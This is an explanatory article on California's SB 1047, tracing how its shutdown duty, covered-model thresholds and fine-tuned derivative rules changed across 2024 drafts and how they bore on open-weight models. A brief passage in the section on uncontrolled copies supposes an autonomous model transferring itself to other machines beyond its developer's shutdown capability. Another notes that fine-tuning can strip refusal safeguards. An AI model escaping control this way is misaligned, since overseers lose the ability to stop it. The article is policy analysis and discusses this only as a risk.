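# SB 1047's shutdown and derivative-model provisions and the open-source campaign against the bill

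## What was SB 1047, and why did downloadable models pose a special problem for it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. Both houses of the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a crippling attack on the power grid, carried out with the help of a model more capable than any that existed at the time.

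Much of the argument over the bill concerned models that anyone can download. One provision required a developer to be able to shut a model down. Another made the developer partly responsible for copies that other people had modified. Opponents said nobody could publish a powerful model under these rules.

### Parameters, fine-tuning and open weights

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer starts with arbitrary values and runs the model over an enormous body of text in batches. After each batch, a training program adjusts the values so that the model predicts the text a little better. For the largest models, training takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The bill measured the size of this training by the total number of arithmetic operations.

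Training a model produces a file of parameters. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can cost far less than the original training. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024).

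Some developers keep their models' parameters to themselves. OpenAI ran its leading models on servers it controlled, so users could send requests and get answers but could not download the parameters. Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the parameters of its Llama models for others to download. Models released this way are called open-weight, although most people in the dispute said "open source". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw a benefit in the practice, because independent experts can examine open models but not closed ones, and a danger, because easy access also makes the models easy to alter.

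A developer can't undo the publication of a model's parameters, because other people's copies will keep working even if the developer deletes its own. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, considered this a danger because nobody could find and switch off every copy if the world ever needed to stop such a model, though he thought the bill dealt gently with the problem.

The developer also cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model, because it runs on the user's machine or a rented one and the developer receives no record of its use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can log requests, look for signs that somebody is planning an attack, and close that person's account.

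People who download a model can also change it. Many developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the parameters can fine-tune the refusals away. SB 1047 accounted for such changes with the term "post-training modification," which covered fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, combining it with other software, and removing its safeguards against misuse.

A thief who copies the parameters of a closed model gains the same freedom, so the bill required protection against theft, including by sophisticated attackers. The developer of an open-weight model releases the parameters deliberately. Safety rules for physical products often rely on the maker's ability to recall, monitor, or repair them, but a developer that has published its parameters can do none of these for copies held by other people. The bill nevertheless gave these developers the same duties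 as all the others it covered.

### What developers had to do

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it, not the legislator who is its author. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit focused on catastrophic AI risk; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group; and Encode Justice, a youth AI policy organisation.

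The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before starting to train a model, to protect it against theft and tampering, build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities, how the tests accounted for later modification by others, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and give the state Attorney General the full version on request.

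The developer had more duties before it released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Afterwards, the developer had to have an outside auditor conduct annual audits from 2026, submit annual statements of compliance, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

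Everything hung on the phrase "critical harm". In the enrolled bill it meant any of these, where a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
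- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harm from combining the model with other software if the model had not contributed materially, and harm that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Because "release" was on that list, publishing a model's weights was one of the acts that could bring a later harm within the bill.

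Until June, the bill instead used the term "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capability to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this definition excluded too many harms. It pointed out that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the robot's creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The committee substituted a narrower exclusion for public information, which later amendments refined.

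The Attorney General was responsible for enforcing the bill and could bring a civil action. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $200 million of training compute, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The court could also award damages. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told journalists in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that developers faced no civil penalty without actual harm or imminent risk, and that no criminal violations remained in the bill. The claim about civil penalties is nearly right, but the enrolled text also allowed them for breaches of its whistleblower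 protections that violated the Labor Code, even if the public suffered no injury. A court could also order a developer to fix a problem before any harm occurred.

### Which models the bill covered

These duties applied only to a "covered model", and the definition of that term changed considerably. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered a model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on standard benchmarks, or one that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

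The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that the words "in 2024" had been left in by mistake during an earlier round of drafting, and that Wiener had agreed to remove them from the main test. The later text of 8 April (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) removed them there but kept the year in the alternative test. A model was now covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power that it could be expected to match a model trained with that many operations in 2024.

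Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so the alternative test, fixed at 2024 performance, would have become cheaper to meet each year. A small company or a university could eventually have trained a covered model on a modest budget. Supporters did not describe the bill that way. The law firm Akin Gump, in *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), told clients in February that models at the threshold would cost over $100 million to train, but the text contained no dollar figure and did not tie the alternative test to cost.

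The 5 June version set the cost threshold and dropped the performance test. To be covered, a newly trained model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the computing power required. Claims that the bill reached startups therefore had some basis in the February and April wording, but much less after 5 June.

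The committee's own amendments of 18 June also counted a sufficiently large fine-tune of a covered model as a covered model. They let a state body revise the operation counts from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. A new model trained for $90 million would therefore have stayed outside the bill however low the regulators set the number of operations. The fixed dollar threshold provided certainty, but the committee acknowledged that if the price of computing fell and models of 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous after all, only the legislature could extend the bill to those trained for less than $100 million.

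### The exemption and the regulator that disappeared

Early versions of the bill let developers of covered models qualify for an exemption from most of its duties. Under the February version, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" before training by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, for instance because the planned model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly had none. By 5 June, the bill called this a "limited duty exemption" and required "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

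To qualify, the developer had to consider later modifications as well as the model's behaviour as shipped. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. This test was at least realistic for open-weight developers, since outsiders would be free to try such fine-tuning.

The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22: a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but had to know before training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint with evident sympathy. Certifying a model before it exists is odd, but the Chamber was wrong to conclude that the bill stopped companies from training frontier models altogether. Under the February and April texts, a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, subject to the full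 set of duties, and could try again after testing the finished model.

The committee abolished the exemption anyway. Its second reason was that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size carry inherent risk, so it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely. After 18 June, every developer of a covered model had the same duties. The $100 million test had narrowed the bill, but this change made it stricter for the few companies it still covered. An open-weight developer among them could no longer avoid the shutdown duty by showing in advance that its model was harmless.

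The bill's intended regulator, the Frontier Model Division, lasted a little longer. As introduced, the bill placed it in the state's Department of Technology, where it would review developers' annual certifications, issue safety standards, accredit auditors, charge fees and advise the Attorney General. It would also appoint an advisory committee on open-source AI to study, among other things, tax credits for open models too small for the bill to cover. Because the Division was about to gain real power over who fell under the law, the June committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models.

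The August amendments abolished the Division, and developers would send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General instead. The Board remained, with nine seats, including one for a member of the open-source community, and now had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. Thezvi traced many of that month's changes to suggestions from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

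### Versions and votes

An objection that was sound in April could be out of date by July, so the dates matter.

| Date (2024) | Text or vote | Main points or result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Bill as introduced | 10^26 operations "in 2024" or similar performance; positive safety determination; Frontier Model Division |
| 8 April | Amended in the Senate | 10^26 operations or computing power for equivalent performance; determination and Division remain |
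| 21 May | Senate vote | 32–1 |
| 5 June | Amended text before the Assembly committee | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million; limited duty exemption; Division |
| 18 June | Assembly committee text | Adds large fine-tunes to the covered models; no exemption; Division under a five-member Board |
| 15 August | Amendments announced (text dated 19 August) | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance"; $10 million minimum for covered fine-tunes; no Division; nine-member Board |
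| 28 August | Assembly vote | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate vote on the amended bill | 30–9 |
| After 29 August | Enrolled bill | The final text, as sent to the governor |

The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 Assembly members in favour of the bill. Some reports give the result as 41–9, which was an earlier count. Recorded opposition came late. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows only one "no" across six committee votes between April and 2 July. In the Senate, one member voted against the bill in May and nine did in August, by which time it was weaker in several respects.

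## What did the shutdown requirement cover, and how was it narrowed?

From April onwards, each version of SB 1047 required the developer of a covered model to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began, unless the model qualified for an exemption that existed until June. The bill did not list the events that should lead to a shutdown, leaving those to the developer's own safety and security protocol.

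The difficulty of meeting the shutdown requirement depended on whether it covered copies of a model on computers the developer didn't control. A developer can routinely stop a model on its own servers by ending the running programs, refusing new requests or cutting the power. To stop a copy on someone else's computer, it would need a shutdown mechanism built into the copy, and anyone with the model's parameters and the code that runs them can remove that mechanism. Between April and the end of August, the legislature rewrote the definition of "full shutdown" at least three times, mostly to settle which computers it covered.

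### The April wording

The California Legislature's 8 April text of the bill defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model, and every copy and derivative of it, on any machine "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including machines that somebody else provided remotely by agreement, such as rented servers. This wording was a problem because the bill defined "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation, and the definition of full shutdown did not specify which person it meant.

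If the requirement covered copies held by anybody, the developer had to be able to shut down every copy of its model outside government offices. Only a switch built into the model could do that, and it would have to keep working no matter how people modified the copies they downloaded. Under that reading, no developer could have published a covered model's parameters unless it had first certified that the model had no hazardous capability.

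But "a person" could also mean whoever had the duty. The developer would then have to be able to stop the copies on machines it owned, controlled or rented, and no others. Much in the text favours this reading. "Custody, control, or possession" looks like a limit, but it would exclude almost nothing if it covered everybody's computers. The words about machines provided by agreement make most sense if the drafters had a particular party to the agreement in mind. The bill also gave shutdown duties to operators of large computing clusters, which would explain why the drafters chose a neutral word to cover both them and developers.

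The shutdown requirement still seems better read as covering only the developer's own machines. However, the security duty in the same text referred to parameters escaping from "the developer's custody", which suggests that the drafters could have named the developer in the shutdown requirement if they had meant to limit it that way. The April text allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation, so a company about to spend $100 million on training would not have wanted to rely on the narrower reading. Open-weight developers had good reason to ask for clearer wording, but the Senate passed the bill on 21 May without it.

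### The licence exception of 5 June

The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". This account calls a nonderivative model developer the original developer. The change ruled out a requirement for a shutdown switch in every copy, since a stranger's laptop belongs to neither party. Part of the problem remained because many people run downloaded models on machines rented from a large cloud company, and those machines were in a cluster operator's possession.

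A new second paragraph dealt with these copies by excluding from full shutdown any covered model accessed through a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. An ordinary open licence fits this description because the developer posts one set of terms and anyone who accepts them may download the model. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a June account of the amendments, linked the exception to a worry among proponents of open models that only closed-source developers could meet the shutdown requirement.

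The exception addressed that worry clumsily, because it depended on how people had obtained the model, not on whether the developer could shut it down. If a developer had vetted applicants before letting them download the parameters, the exception would not have applied, because the developer would have granted access at its discretion. Yet the developer would have had no more ability to shut down those copies than copies it released to everyone.

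The exception could also be read too broadly. Companies commonly offer closed models to the public on standard, non-negotiable terms. If those terms counted as a licence, the exception, read literally, would have released a company from having to shut down a model on its own servers, which was the clearest case for the duty. A court would probably have resisted that reading, but the California Chamber of Commerce had reason to call the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted", in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its analysis for the 18 June hearing.

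### The switch moves into the hardware

The Chamber's larger objection was that developers had to build shutdown capabilities "into their models", which would hinder their open release. This was already a doubtful description of the 5 June text, whose definition of shutdown concerned copies on particular parties' computers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nonetheless accepted that the provision had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and rewrote it.

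Under the new definition, according to the committee's analysis, a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran a model, such as in a data centre, instead of in the model itself. The developer could then publish the parameter file with nothing added to it, and the committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". However, a switch in a data centre cannot shut down copies running elsewhere.

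The committee dropped the licence exception and the whole formula about custody and possession. In its text, full shutdown meant stopping "any of the following":

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

Adding training to the definition was useful because the earlier definitions had mentioned only the operation of a model, and a developer might see signs of danger during training.

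The drafting had two faults. First, "any of", read literally, let a developer claim the capability for a full shutdown if it could halt a training run and nothing else. Second, the text limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled, but set no such limit for the "covered model" on the line above. The committee's other amendments reduced the second fault by classing even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, which brought downloaded copies under the limit. But an exact copy of a covered model is presumably also a covered model, so the duty could still have been read to include copies outside the developer's control. The committee's intention was clear, since its analysis described the duty as one over "rogue models they themselves control".

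The enrolled bill fixed both faults. It defined full shutdown as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

This last change was probably made in the August amendments, though it may date from 3 July. The California Legislature amended the bill on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, and its comparison of the last two versions shows the new wording already in the 22 August text. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, lists "a covered model" without any limit. The summary also lists the Frontier Model Division, the regulator that the August amendments abolished, so it must have been based on the June or July text. The July text is more likely, because it stood for almost seven weeks and the June text for less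 than two, and in that case the change was made in August.

### Three copies under four texts

Suppose a developer with no exemption trains a covered model and runs one copy on its own servers as a paid service. A cloud company hosts a second copy for it by agreement. The developer also publishes the parameters under a standard open licence, and a stranger downloads them and runs a third copy on a home computer. The developer must be able to stop all three copies.

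| Text (2024) | Developer's own service | Copy hosted by the cloud company | Stranger's downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Yes | Yes | No, if "a person" meant the party with the duty; yes, if it meant anybody |
| 5 June | Yes, leaving aside the licence exception's possible misfire | Yes, with the same reservation | No |
| 18 June | Yes | Yes, if the developer controls the copy | No, on the committee's account, though the wording left some doubt |
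| Enrolled bill | Yes | Yes, if the developer controls the copy | No |

Although the definition improved in other ways, it became less clear whether it covered a copy held by a cloud company. The April and 5 June texts explicitly covered machines provided by agreement. Later versions relied on the word "controlled", which the bill never defined. A developer that rents servers and can start and stop the model on them surely controls that copy. Control is less clear if the developer licenses the model to the cloud company, which then manages the servers and sells access to its own customers. A contract that let the developer withdraw the model on demand would look like control, unlike a one-off transfer of the parameters. Developers could therefore have used their contracts to influence how much they had to be able to switch off.

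The stranger's copy raises a question only if it moves to a rented machine in a large data centre. Under the 5 June text, that machine belonged to a cluster operator, and the copy fell outside the definition only because of the standard licence. If the stranger had been a company with a negotiated licence, somebody would have had to be able to stop the copy. From 18 June, the developer's duty no longer depended on the kind of licence. Any duty to be able to stop the stranger's rented machines fell on the cloud company, under a different section of the bill.

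### The duty on computing clusters

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, that could train AI and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster of the minimum size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to establish who the customer was, ask whether it meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to carry out a shutdown.

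The April and 5 June texts required operators of computing clusters to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", but did not define an emergency. The 18 June amendments removed that condition and limited the duty to the resources used to train or run customers' models. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, the duty covered any resources "being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

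The bill defined full shutdown in terms of models, but its section on cloud operators applied the term to machines. In effect, a cloud company had to be able to shut down the machines a very large customer was using. Once the duty applied, it was not limited to covered models. An operator faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. These penalties were much smaller than those for developers.

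The duty on cluster operators partly made up for developers' inability to shut down copies outside their control. If someone downloaded a model and rented an enormous amount of computing power to alter it or run thousands of copies, the operator could have shut down the machines. Most users of a downloaded model would have stayed far below the threshold, because running one copy takes far less computing power than training a model. The section did not cover a firm using its own data centre, since it had no customer to identify or cut off. As with developers, the bill required operators to be able to carry out a shutdown but did not say when they should do so.

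### Disruption and court orders

The 22 August text and the enrolled bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The committee's text of 18 June had no such clause. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. If a power company depended on a model to balance supply and demand, for example, a developer that shut the model down without warning might cause the kind of damage the bill was meant to prevent.

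The clause only required the developer to consider the risk. It did not prohibit a shutdown or explain how to weigh a blackout against the danger from the model. It might have led a developer to warn certain customers first or to stop some derivatives later than others, but the developer still had to be capable of a "prompt" shutdown.

A court could also order a shutdown, separately from the developer's own decision, and the wording of that power changed a good deal. The California Legislature's April text allowed a court to order the deletion of a covered model and its weights only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also allowed a court to order a full shutdown, but did not attach the same condition.

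The 5 June text added a grace period. For violations before 1 January 2026, a court could not order deletion, and it could order a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat to public safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept both remedies in June and summarised them as available only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat, simplifying the 5 June wording. The law firm Orrick (2024) wrote on 19 July that the state could still ask, "in special cases", for the modification, shutdown or deletion of models and derivatives controlled by developers.

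Both names were gone from the enrolled text. The legislature did not amend the bill between 3 July and 19 August, so it must have removed them in the August amendments. Those amendments also changed enforcement in other ways. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an outline of Wiener's changes, listed a limit on civil penalties for violations that caused no harm.

The removal mattered less in law than it may have seemed to. The final bill's remedies still included injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it, and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could presumably have used either to make a developer take a model out of service. The final text also did not make injunctions conditional on harm, whereas earlier versions had allowed preventive orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat. So although the August amendments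 removed the two most alarming words from the enforcement section, they may have made it easier to get an order early. An order to the developer would not have erased the copies on other people's computers under any version of the bill.

### The copies nobody could stop

Open-source developers wanted the shutdown duty to cover only the copies they controlled, which people more worried about the models saw as a gap. The final definition excluded exactly the copies that nobody could recall, which supports thezvi's view that the bill was gentle towards open weights. A company that kept its model on its own servers had to maintain its existing ability to shut down every copy, while one that published its parameters gave up that ability for most copies and faced no obligation under this provision for doing so.

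The gap also included stolen copies and copies that an autonomous model had managed to transfer to other machines, since both are outside the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had opened its analysis with a warning from AI company employees about losing control of autonomous systems. In that event, the shutdown capability would have helped only if the developer used it before the model escaped. After an escape, the bill's remaining measures were the developer's duty to report it within 72 hours and whatever a cluster operator could switch off.

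It is hard to see how the shutdown duty could have been extended to copies outside a developer's control without effectively banning the publication of models, unless someone invented a switch that a determined user could not remove. A rule for copies that cannot be recalled has to apply before release. The bill had such a rule: it required developers to take reasonable care over what derivatives might do, and the words "controlled by a developer" did not limit that duty.

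## When did a fine-tuned copy become someone else's responsibility?

Under SB 1047, the original developer's duty of care covered derivatives of its model, except those that counted as someone else's. The bill therefore needed a rule for how much further training made a downloaded model count as the new developer's own. It had no such rule until June 2024, and the legislature changed the rule twice before the bill reached the governor.

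As long as a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative, the original developer remained responsible for it and the fine-tuner had almost no duties. Once it counted as a new covered model, the fine-tuner took on the full duties of a developer. A very low threshold for becoming a new covered model would have put hobbyists under rules meant for the largest AI companies, while a very high one would have left the original developer responsible for large projects it had no part in.

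### No line in April

SB 1047's April text defined a derivative model as any model derived from another, including a modified or unmodified copy and a model combined with other software. The only exception was an "entirely independently trained" model. If a company downloaded a covered model and trained it with ten times the computing power the original developer had used, the result would still have been a derivative, because it started from the original model's parameters.

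In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a June commentary on the amendments, thezvi described this as the bill's most serious fault at the time. He thought it could have made anyone who published a model's parameters liable for essentially unrelated models that others later trained on top of it.

The definition could also have let large developers avoid most of the bill's duties, which applied only to covered models that were not derivatives. A model could be a derivative even if the original was not a covered model. Suppose a company had downloaded a small open-weight model, far below the bill's threshold, and trained it with 2×10^26 operations. Read literally, the April text made the result a derivative, so the company would have avoided those duties. The developer of the small model would have had none to begin with. A court might have rejected that reading, but the wording gave companies a reason to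 start training from someone else's parameters.

### A quarter of the original training

The California Legislature's text of 5 June added a second exception, under which a model was no longer a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. Thezvi called this "The Big Fix" and said it was close to what he had proposed. He thought a fine-tuner who exceeded that threshold should take over responsibility, but that below it the original developer had done most of the work and should still bear the consequences.

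thezvi rejected the idea that any fine-tuning should end the original developer's responsibility. He argued that safeguards on an open-weight model are trivial to undo, so such a rule would amount to having no rules for open models. This is a good argument against setting the threshold at zero, but it does not favour 25 percent over 10 or 50, and he was willing to "talk price" on the figure.

Under the 5 June text, a model that passed the 25 percent threshold stopped being a derivative, but it became a covered model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The text did not specify whether that training included the original developer's. Suppose the original developer had used slightly more than 10^26 operations and a fine-tuner added 4×10^25. If both amounts counted, the result was a covered model. If only the fine-tuner's training counted, the result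 was far below the compute threshold, and nobody had a developer's duties for it.

To tell whether it had passed the 25 percent line, a fine-tuner also needed to know how many operations had gone into training the original model. It could count its own operations, but a file of parameters does not record the original total. The 5 June text therefore required developers who gave others access to a model in a form that allowed fine-tuning to tell them enough to work out whether they had passed the line. In effect, as thezvi put it, developers had to say how many operations they had used "so we can divide by four".

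The disclosure duty did not require a developer to publish how much computing power it had used to train a model, but anyone who released a model openly would have had little choice. The duty would also have applied to a company that kept its parameters private but let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. It did not apply to developers that had qualified for the limited duty exemption, so a company fine-tuning an exempt model might not have been able to tell when it had become responsible for its copy.

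### A fixed number of operations

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed number in its amendments of 18 June. A copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations was a derivative. A model created by fine-tuning a covered model with 3×10^25 operations or more was a covered model in its own right, which removed the uncertainty over inherited training. (A fine-tune of exactly 3×10^25 operations met both definitions, a slip unlikely to trouble anybody.)

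The committee also rewrote the definition of "developer". The earlier definition covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with exclusions that included end users and application developers using other people's models. The new one covered the person who performed the initial training of a covered model, from scratch or by a large enough fine-tune. It also removed the disclosure duty, since a fine-tuner no longer needed to know anything about the original model's training to tell when responsibility shifted.

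The change from a percentage to a fixed number mattered little for the smallest covered models but a great deal for larger ones.

| Operations used to train the original | Line under the 5 June text | Line under the 18 June text | The fixed line as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 30 percent |
| 10^27 | 2.5×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3 percent |

The two rules set the same threshold for an original model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations. For larger models, the fixed threshold ended the original developer's responsibility after less fine-tuning, and the difference grew with each new generation of models.

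If a company had fine-tuned a model trained with 10^27 operations, using another 2×10^26, it would have used twice the number of operations that could bring a new model under the bill. The 5 June text would still have classed the result as a derivative, because the company had added only 20 percent, and left the original developer responsible for it. The 18 June text would have made the company a developer with the full set of duties.

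But with the fixed number, the bill no longer followed thezvi's principle that whoever did most of the work should be responsible. Somebody who added 3 percent to the training of a very large model would have become the developer of the result, even though nearly all of its abilities came from the original. Developers of the largest open-weight models gained most from this change. A company planning a substantial fine-tune of such a model was worse off than two weeks earlier.

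The committee also closed what it called a "derivative model" loophole. The earlier definition of a derivative included unmodified copies, even those the original developer still held. The committee worried that a company could train a model, copy the file to other hardware and claim that the copy was exempt as a derivative. Its amendments made developers responsible for "covered models and covered model derivatives."

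The loophole was probably narrower than the committee feared. A developer had to meet the pre-training duties before it had a model to copy, and the 5 June text placed the pre-release duties on the developer of the "nonderivative version", which would still have been the same company. Even so, the amendment meant the Attorney General would not have to argue the point.

### Thirteen trillion tokens and 200,000

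The committee doubted its own threshold of 3×10^25 operations. It wrote that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third as much compute as the original training, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible."

The committee illustrated the problem with two figures measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. At about 2,048 tokens per example, that came to roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee saw "a clear disconnect" between the two figures.

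The fine-tuning used about one token for every 65 million in the original training. A threshold of 30 percent of the original 13 trillion tokens would be 3.9 trillion, nearly 20 million times the amount at which OpenAI's customers could expect to notice a difference.

Neither figure is strong evidence about danger. The committee warned that the leaked number might not be entirely reliable, and a model whose behaviour has begun to change may only be writing in a different tone. Experiments on models are needed to show how easily fine-tuning can remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities. Still, the gap between the figures is so wide that the committee's point would hold even if the leaked one were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

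The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, once there was better evidence about how much fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but the same threshold determined both how much alteration the original developer had to anticipate and how much fine-tuning made someone else a developer under the bill. Lowering it to match the evidence about small fine-tunes would have reduced the original developer's responsibility. It would also have required audits and safety protocols from people with tiny budgets, including students if the threshold were anywhere near 200,000 tokens.

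### The $10 million floor

After the amendments of 3 July, the bill still used only the number of computing operations to decide when a fine-tuned copy became a new covered model, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. In August, the legislature added a cost test, so a fine-tune created a new covered model only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and the computing power cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices.

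The $10 million threshold protected fine-tuners from two developments. As computing became cheaper, ever smaller companies would have been able to afford 3×10^25 operations, and starting in 2027 a state agency could have lowered that number. In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the change as further protection for open source. He wrote that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer, and that no agency could change that amount.

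The $10 million floor also weakened the committee's answer to its own doubt. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $10 million buys 10^25, a third of the starting threshold of 3×10^25. Lowering the threshold below that would have had no effect. Once 3×10^25 operations cost less than $10 million, lowering it at all would have covered nobody new. Thezvi presumed that prices would fall that far by January 2027, the deadline for the agency's first revision. If he was right, the agency could in practice only have raised the threshold.

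The August amendments addressed another problem specific to open-weight models, which several parties often fine-tune in turn. A company might download a copy that others had already fine-tuned by an unknown amount, add a little training of its own and unknowingly push the total past the threshold. Calvin wrote that under the amended bill, a person had obligations only if they alone had done the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning.

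This raised the question of whether five companies could split a large project into small pieces. Calvin relied on the common law to prevent deliberate evasion, but the bill addressed this more directly. It defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that planned the work together could have counted as one developer.

Unconnected fine-tuners were a harder case. If four strangers had fine-tuned the same model in succession, each using 10^25 operations, none of them would have become a developer, even though their combined total exceeded the threshold. The original developer would presumably have remained responsible, since each step was too small to create a new model. But if a court had counted the steps together, the model would no longer have counted as a derivative and would have become a covered model with no developer.

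### Four fine-tunes and two prices

An assumed price of $1 million per 10^24 operations makes the final rule easier to follow. At that price, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, which was realistic for mid-2024. Foley & Lardner treated the bill's two thresholds for new models as roughly equal, and thezvi cited a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips.

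Three companies fine-tune the same covered model at that price, spending $5 million, $20 million and $40 million. The price of computing then falls to a fifth of that, and a fourth company repeats the $40 million job for $8 million. The California Legislature's enrolled text classifies the four models as follows.

| Cost of the fine-tune | Operations | At least 3×10^25 operations? | More than $10 million? | Result |
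|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5×10^24 | No | No | Not a new covered model |
| $20 million | 2×10^25 | No | Yes | Derivative |
| $40 million | 4×10^25 | Yes | Yes | New covered model |
| $8 million, after the price falls | 4×10^25 | Yes | No | Not a new covered model |

Only the company that spent $40 million becomes a developer. The fourth company does the same amount of training but has no duties, because the bill used the market price at the start of fine-tuning, which was lower for that company. At that price, a company would have to exceed 5×10^25 operations before its fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

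The two tests set the same threshold when 3×10^25 operations cost exactly $10 million, or about $33 million per 10^26 operations. At higher prices, only the number of operations determines whether a fine-tune creates a new covered model, because any run that reaches 3×10^25 operations also costs more than $10 million. At lower prices, only the cost matters.

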